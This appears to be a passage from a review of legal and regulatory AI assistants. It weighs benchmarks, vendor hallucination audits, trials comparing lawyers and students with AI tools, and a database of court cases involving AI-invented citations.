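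After the Swiss benchmark, Uenal proposed fine-tuning models to correct false premises, but none of these experiments did this. Preference pairs would suit this training well. For example, if the question wrongly says "Article 24 sets a 72-hour deadline" and the prompt includes the article's text, the preferred answer would correct the user and the rejected one would accept the error.

Fan and colleagues trained an agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web and an index of 16 Chinese statutes. The index contains all past versions of each statute, with the dates each version was in force. They rewarded the agent only when its final answer was correct, and did not tell it to include dates in its searches. Over 112 training steps, the number of searches that mentioned a date still rose from about 100 to over 250.

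In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the question was whether a recorded will could override a notarised one. Under the law at the time it could not, but the Civil Code changed the rule in 2021. The agent learned of the change from the web, then fetched the old law from the index and answered correctly.

The agent averaged 55.9 over seven tasks, compared with 50.6 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Almost all of this lead comes from one task, reciting an article as it stood in a given year, on which the agent scored 96.7 and DeepSeek 63.3. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek 48.4. DeepSeek had no sources to consult, so the difference in recitation mainly shows the value of an index with dates. Comparing the agent with other search agents is a somewhat better test of the method, because Fan and colleagues built them on the same base model and trained them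 on the same questions. The best of these averaged 39.2, but it had only web search, so the index probably explains much of that gap too.

### Training the search model

Deußer and colleagues also trained the search step, starting from LegalBERT, a small network trained on legal text. LegalBERT had learned legal vocabulary but not how to match questions with passages. Without further training, it found the right passage among its first ten results only about a quarter of the time.

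In the first round of training, each question was rewritten as a claim with about 80% of its words hidden, and the network was trained to fill them in using the right passage. In the second, the network was given batches of 16 questions with their passages and trained to place each question closer to its own passage than to the other 15. The final system combined the network's scores with those of keyword search.

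| Search method | recall@10 on ObliQA |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT, untuned | 0.256 |
| After the first round | 0.495 |
| After the second round | 0.732 |
| Combined with keyword search | 0.774 |
| Keyword search alone | 0.678 |
| E5-large-v2, a general search model, untuned | 0.758 |

ObliQA is their set of questions about the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. The rise from 0.256 to 0.732 is large mainly because the starting score was so low. Plain keyword search, which needs no training, reached 0.678, and an untuned general model beat the tuned LegalBERT when each was used alone. The full combination leads that general model by only 0.016. Deußer and colleagues did not report the general model combined with keyword search, which might have closed the gap. They also decided how long to train using the same questions they scored the systems on, which slightly favours their system.

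Their tuned network is also about a third the size of the general one, so it takes less compute to run. Adding keyword search moved many correct passages higher up the list, where a model is more likely to use them. The original ObliQA drew its training and test questions partly from the same documents, so Deußer and colleagues divided it again by document before they began.

Ready-made search models trained on law do not always beat general ones. The law-trained Kanon 2 came first out of 21 models on *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), which ranks search models on legal texts. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026) reports later scores on the same benchmark of 81.9 for Kanon 2 and 70.8 for a general model from OpenAI. But *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which used Canadian case law, found Kanon 2 slightly behind the general models, and one of Google's Gemini models came first. A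 firm choosing a search model should therefore compare a few on its own rules, with keyword search as the baseline, before it pays for training.

### The cost of keeping weights current

Matak and Chudziak (2025) argue in *GAIus* that a model fine-tuned on many statutes might need retraining every few days because legislatures change the law so often. They used retrieval instead, which raised GPT-4o mini's score from 31% to 86% on questions about the Polish Civil Code from entrance exams for legal apprenticeships.

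Computing is a small part of the work of updating a fine-tuned model when the law changes. Each training run took Bashir and colleagues nine to ten hours on one graphics card, and the whole Ontario study took less than five hours. The larger part is writing new examples for the amended provisions and checking that the model gives the new rules and still gives the unchanged ones correctly.

Models also recall some versions of a law less well than others. Fan and colleagues asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years. All of them did best on versions from around 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on both earlier and later ones. Retraining on the newest text may therefore only change which years' versions a model recalls poorly. One proposed solution, LexTempus, keeps the main model fixed and adds small adapters as the law develops, but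 Prior and colleagues point out that it adapts only after the new law has appeared in its training data.

An index needs upkeep too, because someone has to obtain the current text with either method. Legislatures often publish amendments as instructions to replace words, and language models cannot yet carry these out safely. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2025 experiment in which the merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. If such an error gets into an index, the operator can correct the one affected passage as soon as someone notices it, but if it gets into the training data, the operator has to correct the examples and retrain the model.

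## Error audits of finished legal and regulatory assistants

A firm that buys a finished legal assistant usually can't see which model it uses or how it searches, so it has to judge the product by its answers. In early 2024 LexisNexis, one of the two dominant US vendors, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at the other, Thomson Reuters, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". That spring, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of the vendors' products on 202 questions about US law and found errors in 17% to 33% of the answers (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). These rates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe products from 2024, but the dispute over what counts as an error is still relevant to anyone comparing products.

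### The 2024 audit of US research tools

The questions included 80 on general legal research, 70 on differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 with false premises. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick ones that the products got wrong. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had seen only the written instructions, gave the same grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77).

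Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. For example, if someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, the answer "Yes" is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* and incomplete if it cites nothing. It is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, because that case is about police questioning. A refusal to answer is also incomplete.

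| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

(The fifth column is calculated from the three before it.) Ask Practical Law AI had as low an error rate as Lexis+ AI only because most of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers contained an error. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to be marked wrong, since one false sentence was enough to count the whole answer as an error.

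Checking that the cited source exists would not have caught many of the errors. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, a real case that had overturned that rule. Westlaw's product attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. It also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as no longer good law, which would have removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

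The causes of hallucination differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions when it answered from memory, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products did better, but the comparison only roughly indicates what retrieval adds. The researchers had told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it guess more often. Also, when incomplete answers are excluded, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

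### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and cases, and gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (Price 2024, *New Findings*). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw product, which the study had not tested. Both objections were fair, although Magesh and colleagues say the company had turned down three earlier requests for access. They then tested the Westlaw product and found an error rate about twice that of the other two.

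Thomson Reuters next objected to the questions, some of which were of kinds it rarely or never saw from customers. In its own tests on hundreds of real research questions, graded by two lawyers with a third to settle disagreements, accuracy was about 90%. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose and do not claim that their rates reflect everyday use. But unusual questions can't explain the whole gap between 90% and the 42% they found for Westlaw, because errors were also common on the general research questions. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would still have raised Westlaw to only 67%. Looser grading may explain the rest, but outsiders can't check because the company did not define an accurate answer or include its questions in its reply.

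In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its rival and explained that it had never promised perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In practice this means that each link leads to a real document. Lexis+ AI could keep that promise and still mislead the user on one question in six. Magesh and colleagues point out that a product that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question could keep it too. Writing for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people say "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because "hallucination" is often used only for fabrications. That would help buyers if the vendor also explains what it counts as an error.

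LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant soon after the test, and Magesh and colleagues say their results do not cover it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions. The 17% and 33% figures therefore cannot be taken as error rates for products on sale in December 2026. But a new version does not prove that the problem is gone, and a buyer can reasonably ask for test results on it.

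### Unsupported claims and contradicted claims

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems whose parts are known, combining each of two search methods with each of four models. They asked the systems 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Every system sometimes made claims that its sources did not support.

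Their method comes from an earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and one legal expert checked them. Each system put ten passages of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) into the prompt. A program then used GPT-4 to split each answer into single factual claims and label each one. A claim is unsupported if it follows from neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage, and contradicted if the evidence supports the opposite.

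Suppose a system is asked how to report a data breach under the GDPR. Its answer correctly counts the 72-hour deadline from when the firm becomes aware of the breach, and adds that most authorities provide an online form. If the passages don't mention forms, the claim about them is unsupported, though it may well be true. If the answer instead counts the 72 hours from when the breach happens, the passages contradict it, and a firm that relies on it has the wrong deadline.

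The table shows the share of answers with at least one such claim:

| Search | Model | GDPR: unsupported | GDPR: contradicted | Civil code: unsupported | Civil code: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | GPT-5 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Keyword | GPT-4 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Keyword | Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 20.8% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Keyword | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
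| By meaning | GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| By meaning | GPT-4 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| By meaning | Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| By meaning | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |

Keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest share of answers with unsupported claims, at 8% on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR. In the worst systems, both built on Llama, nearly half of the answers had at least one unsupported claim.

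A system can rank well or badly depending on which errors are counted. With search by meaning, GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 54 of its 149 GDPR answers (36.2%), the second-worst result of the eight systems, but a contradicted claim in only eight (5.3%), the best result. A compliance department that wants to trace every sentence to a source would reject this system, while one that mainly fears wrong statements of law might choose it.

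The figures for contradicted claims are too unreliable for that choice. Das and colleagues compared the program's labels with those of an expert, who had found seven contradicted claims among 453 about the GDPR. The program caught one of the seven, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 37 others. On the civil code it caught eight of 24 contradicted claims. It was much better at recognising unsupported claims, with an F1 of 70% on the GDPR and 58% on the civil code. The 5.3% could therefore consist largely of false alarms, while real contradictions went unnoticed.

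Das and colleagues describe contradicted claims as the more serious part of the unsupported ones, yet in five of the table's 16 comparisons, more answers had a contradicted claim than an unsupported one. This may be because a claim that conflicts with the reference answer can still match a retrieved passage and so count as supported. The 8.3% for the best system on the civil code is therefore not an upper limit on its errors, since the same system made contradicted claims in 16.6% of its answers.

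The comparison between models on the civil code is also flawed, because the systems worked from passages of different quality. The passages covered about 91% of the reference answers' claims in the two GPT systems but only 65% in the Llama and Mixtral systems. The same keyword search should find the same passages whichever model writes the answer, so something other than the model must have differed. Worse passages may therefore explain part of the poor French results for Llama and Mixtral.

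### Length and relevance

As in the Westlaw test, longer answers had more chances to fail. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, of which 1.5% were unsupported, while Mixtral with search by meaning made six, of which 4.7% were unsupported. Mixtral's claims were about three times as likely to be unsupported, but almost the same share of each system's answers contained an unsupported claim (20.1% for GPT-5 and 21.5% for Mixtral). The rate per answer matters to someone who pastes the whole answer into a policy, though the rate per claim might matter more to someone who reads only the first lines.

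Among the answers from GPT-5 with keyword search that contained unsupported claims, half of those on the GDPR and 11 of the 14 on the civil code contained only one. A reviewer could often fix such an answer by deleting one sentence, but would first have to find it among many sound ones.

A supported claim can still be beside the point. For keyword search with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the claims divide as follows:

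| Where the claim finds support | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The reference answer | 49.6% |
| Only a passage relevant to the question | 47.5% |
| Only an irrelevant passage | 1.4% |
| Nowhere | 1.5% |

Much of the second group is probably correct extra detail, because the reference answers are short, but some may come from a neighbouring provision that does not apply to the case. Magesh and colleagues would count a claim based on an inapplicable rule as a hallucination, whereas Das and colleagues count it as supported if the rule was in a retrieved passage. So comparing the 8–20% for the best system with the 17–33% for the 2024 products doesn't show progress.

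### Questions from an expert, and false premises

Because GPT-4 had written the benchmark questions, Das and colleagues also had an outside legal expert write 142 new ones, half on each law. They tested six of the eight systems on these, leaving out Mixtral, and concluded that the main trends held. The Llama systems did remain among the worst. But keyword search with GPT-5, the best system on the first set, now made unsupported claims in 22.5% of its GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil-code answers. The rates for GPT-4 with search by meaning were 4.2% and 8.5%, partly because it made fewer claims per answer.

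Error rates from small samples are unstable, as the results on false-premise questions show. One such question asks how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. The original benchmark has only 13 of these questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code, so a single answer changes the share of answers with unsupported claims by 12.5 or 20 percentage points. Keyword search with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on any of the 13. Keyword search with Mixtral made at least one on each of the five civil code questions, but the resulting 100% rate is nearly meaningless with so few questions.

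The expert's set has more of them. The published percentages imply 57 false-premise questions and 58 general ones, and pooling both laws gives these shares of answers with an unsupported claim:

| Search | Model | False premise | General research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | GPT-5 | 32% | 22% |
| Keyword | GPT-4 | 16% | 17% |
| Keyword | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 33% |
| By meaning | GPT-5 | 32% | 16% |
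| By meaning | GPT-4 | 9% | 3% |
| By meaning | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 24% |

Five of the six systems did worse on questions with false premises, so such questions are probably harder, though 57 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely for any one system. These rates don't show how often a system accepted the false premise. A model could correctly explain that no registry exists, add one unsupported sentence about something else, and still be counted as failing.

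In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. They graded these questions more generously, also accepting answers that only reported finding no relevant sources. Some of the premises were also easy to doubt, such as that a pedestrian could commit theft by blocking sunlight from someone's solar panels.

### The EU AI Act challenge

A buyer also needs to know whether a purpose-built assistant beats a general model that has access to the same law. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) compared five purpose-built assistants with three general systems between May and August 2026, using 110 open questions about the EU AI Act. GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval answered as many questions correctly as the two best purpose-built assistants, give or take one.

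Each question has up to five criteria. For example, a correct answer to the question of when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk must mention high-impact capabilities, the presumption that applies above a certain amount of training compute, the Commission's power to designate a model itself, and the fact that either route is enough. GPT-5.4 judged three times whether each criterion was met. The table shows the results when each system received only the question, except for the last column, which shows the share of questions with all criteria met when the system also had to deal with a long conversation and a sceptical user.

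| System | All criteria met | Questions failed | Expected provisions cited | Concision of answer | Concision of references | All criteria met, sceptical user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 10–11 | 95.7% | 77.3 | 57.5 | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4% | 11–12 | 90.5% | 67.2 | 53.2 | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 12 | 93.9% | 83.1 | 83.4 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 12 | 89.7% | 67.9 | 52.3 | 84.8% |
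| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 20–21 | 70.8% | 51.9 | 50.9 | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 21–22 | 67.7% | 39.6 | 41.1 | 85.2% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 32 | 53.6% | 51.1 | 48.9 | 76.7% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 41 | 66.0% | 74.1 | 68.2 | 61.8% |

Ranges appear where the judge's three runs differed. A score of 89.4% means about one answer in nine missed at least one required point. A compliance department that asks ten such questions a day would receive an incomplete or wrong answer almost daily. Users could not spot these answers by their tone, because 99.2% of the judgments on tone were positive, including those for the weakest systems.

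Virgolin and colleagues rank the systems by the geometric mean of eight scores, which also cover tone, speed and less strict versions of correctness. The top three are Pharos Labs (about 92), Ansvar AI (87) and GPT-5.5 with retrieval (84). Almost all the difference between them comes from concision. Without the two concision scores, their geometric means would be 94.7, 94.5 and 94.4.

A reviewer who opens every cited article has much less to read with Pharos Labs. The two products also named the expected paragraph of an article three to five percentage points more often than GPT-5.5 with retrieval. The score for references is the number of expected provisions divided by that number plus any extra ones. An answer that cites the one article needed and one other therefore scores 50, even if the extra article is helpful. The general systems were instructed to keep their answers concise but were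 not told to limit references, so a firm might narrow the gap by changing a sentence in the prompt, though nobody has tested this.

Three of the five purpose-built assistants did clearly worse than GPT-5.5 with retrieval, a set-up that used an ordinary software library to put five excerpts of the Act into the prompt. A specialised product therefore does not necessarily beat a system that a firm could build itself. The specialised products did better than the general model in the 2024 comparison, but that model had to answer from memory.

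For the last column, each system received a prepared conversation about the Act, answered the question, and then answered again after the user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with web search failed about five more questions than before. The model with built-in search failed six fewer, perhaps because the objection prompted it to improve poor answers. The prepared conversation also contained correct explanations of the Act, which could have helped, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the objection and the conversation.

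### How far to trust the 89.4%

Some of the failures are disputable. Two questions concern whether an AI system used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III counts as high-risk if it only organises information or only detects patterns in past decisions. An answer meets the criteria only if it gives a clear "no", so "not necessarily" fails. The systems failed these criteria in 45 and 43 of 48 judgments. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the question writer's preference may partly explain these failures.

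The cautious answer may be the better one. According to the prepared conversation in the same benchmark, the exemption for such limited tasks does not apply to systems that profile people, so a plain "no" would be bad advice for a company whose system profiles job applicants. If both criteria were dropped, GPT-5.5 with retrieval might have failed nine or ten questions, and most of the other systems would also score better.

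Other failures are more clearly the systems' fault. In one question, a contractor runs a region's gas supply, adapts an AI system it has licensed, and uses it under its own brand. The contractor therefore has the duties of both a provider and a deployer (an organisation that uses the system). In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer did not cover both sets of duties. An assistant that explains only the provider's duties would leave a gap in the contractor's compliance plan.

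An answer could also pass despite containing errors. If it meets every criterion but adds an invented deadline, it still passes, because the judge checks only for the listed points. The 10.6% figure is therefore not a hallucination rate and can't be compared with the figures from the two other audits. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 judgments sampled, which is good evidence that the judge applied the criteria as written, but not that the criteria were right. One person wrote the criteria and a second reviewed them.

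Several choices may have favoured GPT-5.5. The judge comes from the same company. The question writer could see trial answers from GPT-5.4 and other general models while refining the criteria, so the criteria may suit the way such models write. The answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026, but an amending regulation with new deadlines entered into force on 27 July, while the tests were still running. A product that had already added the new deadlines could have lost marks for giving them.

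The entrants are not a representative sample of the market. The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five took part. Those who expected to do badly had good reason to decline. Entrants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and the two that did had the lowest overall scores. The average product may therefore be worse than these five, though some products that were not entered could be better.

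The German company regenold organised and fully funded the challenge, and all three authors are affiliated with it. The company has no obvious reason to prefer one entrant to another. But the contest ends with advice to demand benchmark results before buying, which brings attention to regenold because it has just published a benchmark. The code is public, so competitors and customers can repeat the test.

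They could also fill its largest gap, which is that no system answered from memory. All three general systems had retrieval or web search, so the 89.4% does not show what retrieval contributed. The AI Act is widely discussed, and GPT-5.5 might have answered many of the questions without being given any text. Running it on the same 110 questions with no sources would show how many of its correct answers depended on the excerpts. Beauchemin and Khoury tested their models without sources in this way on Quebec insurance.

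## Trials with lawyers and records of errors in practice

An assistant that fails one question in nine may still be more accurate than the person who would otherwise answer. Few tests compare assistants with lawyers, because lawyers' time is expensive. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* legal research study of October 2025, practising lawyers, ChatGPT and three assistants built for legal work answered the same 200 questions about US law. All four products scored higher than the lawyers on average.

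### Lawyers and assistants on the same questions

US law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, chose questions typical of everyday practice and supplied reference answers. Lawyers from another US firm had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. Three purpose-built assistants (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which could search the web, answered in July 2025. At least two graders, drawn from lawyers and law librarians, then marked each anonymised answer. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and form 10%.

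The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the purpose-built assistants' average accuracy of 80%. The assistants scored six points higher on sources on average, but ChatGPT led on questions that needed the most recent guidance because it could search the open web. Regulatory questions often need recent guidance, so a closed legal database can be a disadvantage if the vendor updates it slowly.

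Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. Together, these margins would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the published overall scores show a lead of five to nine. The 31 points may refer to the best product on each question. The overall scores are a safer guide to the size of the lead.

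Lawyers outscored the AI tools on four of the ten question types. Vals AI credits their grasp of context, judgment in combining sources, and handling of questions that span several jurisdictions. The evidence on the last point is thin. Only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and scores on them were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop, unlike every other participant's. Only one question required a survey of all 50 states. The lawyers and ChatGPT both answered it correctly and completely but cited few sources, while Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary.

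The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the products. They tended to write short, correct answers that left out some of the expected points, so they lost marks more often for omissions than for being entirely wrong. A compliance officer might reasonably prefer omissions.

One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, so it also tested how participants handle a false premise. The lawyers and three of the four products identified the error and applied the right law. Vals AI excluded the question from the scores.

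The study probably overstates somewhat how well the products perform. Vendors volunteered and could withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. At least one participant is a customer of Vals AI. Each question came with a note on which jurisdiction's law to search, leaving less research to do. The lawyers all came from one firm, so 69% is not a reliable figure for lawyers in general.

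A comparison with law professors gave a similar result. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, participants wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. Sixteen professors wrote short answers and then compared anonymised pairs of answers. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* reports that the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in about three quarters of 2,918 comparisons. Contract law is among the best-documented subjects in law, so the theory of rare facts predicts that models will do well on it. The professors were also judging explanations, where clear writing matters a lot, but clear writing does not make up for getting a reporting deadline in a little-known circular wrong.

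### Long assignments done by agents

Much legal work consists of longer assignments that involve reading a client's files and producing a memo, a contract or a marked-up draft. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 to test agents on such work. An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself, such as opening files, running code and editing documents. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion listed for that task.

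*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's first results. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1% of the tasks, the most of any model tested. Each attempt cost about $51 and took 22 minutes. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* ranks 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, and the best score by 19 November 2026 was 27.1%. The table shows six of the models.

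| Model | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% | $10.55 | 29 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% | $0.12 | 6 |
| Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% | $7.08 | 15 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% | $12.87 | 74 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17.5% | 94.8% | $6.52 | 29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% | $7.33 | 50 |

A model can meet 96% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because passing a task requires meeting all of its many criteria. Suppose a task has 35 criteria, and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is 0.963³⁵, or about 27%. At 94.6% per criterion, the chance falls to 14%. Small differences in thoroughness therefore produce large differences in the share of tasks passed.

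The share of criteria met matters more than the share of tasks passed if a lawyer will review the draft, but less if a bank would file it unreviewed.

The low pass rates may also reflect grading mistakes. Two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the work, and the final score is the average of their pass rates. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with 35 criteria would pass only about 70% of the time.

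The leaderboard includes no lawyers, so it can't show whether a lawyer would do better than 27%. The lawyers in the *VLAIR* study often gave correct answers that lacked some expected points, and Harvey's rule would count each such answer as a failure. A fair comparison would have lawyers do some of the same tasks under the same grading.

Changes in how the models were tested may also account for part of the rise from 7.1% to 27.1%. Between the two tests, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met, each of which made its task impossible to pass. Vals AI also changed the software around the models, for example to let an agent continue after it ran out of space for text.

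The 44 models passed an average of 22.5% of the data privacy and cybersecurity tasks, which are probably the closest to regulatory work. Only energy and natural resources tasks had a higher average pass rate. The agents had no internet access, so they had to recall any law that was not in the client's files. A good score in one legal test did not guarantee a good score in this one. Claude Fable 5.1 led the Thai comparison with and without search, but its successor, Fable 5.2, passed only 5% of Harvey's tasks.

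Harvey builds systems around other companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in law firms concluding that a model alone isn't enough. Grupen and colleagues do conclude that no single model suits all legal work and that the best systems will combine several. Independent runs, such as the one by Vals AI, reduce this concern. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes another, on a separate version that also has 120 private tasks, but its scores can't be compared with those of Vals AI.

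Harvey's analysis of what the agents did is useful even if Harvey has a stake in the results. Agents that checked their draft and then changed it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that stopped after the first draft scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model's pass rate is 7.1%. However, better models may revise more often, so revision may not have caused the higher scores.

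### Randomised trials of people using the tools

Most firms will have their staff work with language models rather than use the models on their own. To measure what the models add, researchers assign people at random to work with or without them. In the first such trial of legal analysis, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

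*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then compared two newer kinds of tool, Vincent AI and o1-preview. Vincent AI is a retrieval product from the legal database company vLex. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, reasons at length before it answers but had no legal database. The 127 participants, law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Practising lawyers helped design the assignments, which included a client email, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement.

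The figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) and, for the students without AI, from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | Without AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations found, in total | 4 | 3 | 11 |

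Quality improved mostly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. With o1-preview, the legal analysis was also deeper on three assignments. Of the two tools, only o1-preview clearly improved accuracy, and only when the students had to analyse a single document that the researchers had supplied. The limited gain in accuracy is the least encouraging result for compliance work, because good writing doesn't make up for a wrong deadline in a memo and may make the error more persuasive.

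Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50–130% on five assignments. Time savings can't account for all of the gains, since finishing in 37% less time raises output per hour by only 59%. The figures must also include the higher quality scores, so a firm that read them as hours saved would overestimate the savings.

The hallucination counts favour retrieval, with 3 for Vincent and 11 for o1-preview, but they are small. If the two tools were equally likely to lead to hallucinations, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview were in roughly 250 assignments, so at most about 4% of the assignments contained one. Participants working without AI produced four, which shows that people also put false material into legal work on their own. The difference between three with Vincent and four without AI is too small to support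 the claim in vLex's press release that its product hallucinated less than humans.

These rates apply to work that students could correct before handing it in, so they are weak evidence of what either tool would produce unreviewed. A specialist who already knows the rules might also gain less than the students did. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools.

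A later trial suggests that the benefit does depend on how good someone's work already is. Four Minnesota professors had about 100 upper-level students complete a sequence of tasks, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, and using it at the start did not reduce the students' later understanding of the law. But the TaxProf Blog reports that early use tended to improve weak first drafts and make strong ones worse. An experienced compliance lawyer who starts from a model's draft could therefore write a worse memo than she would have alone.

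### Court decisions about invented material

Outside experiments, the largest record of errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and occasionally when AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He says the database does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented and defended them when challenged. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

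Lawyers are a minority in the database. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal texts, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, because many courts only issued a warning. The database's total of more than 2,000 entries is therefore not a count of punished lawyers.

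Three rulings from 2026 show how these errors occur and how courts respond:

- In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The federal appeals court wrote that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".
- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court fined each of the lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that lighter penalties might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.
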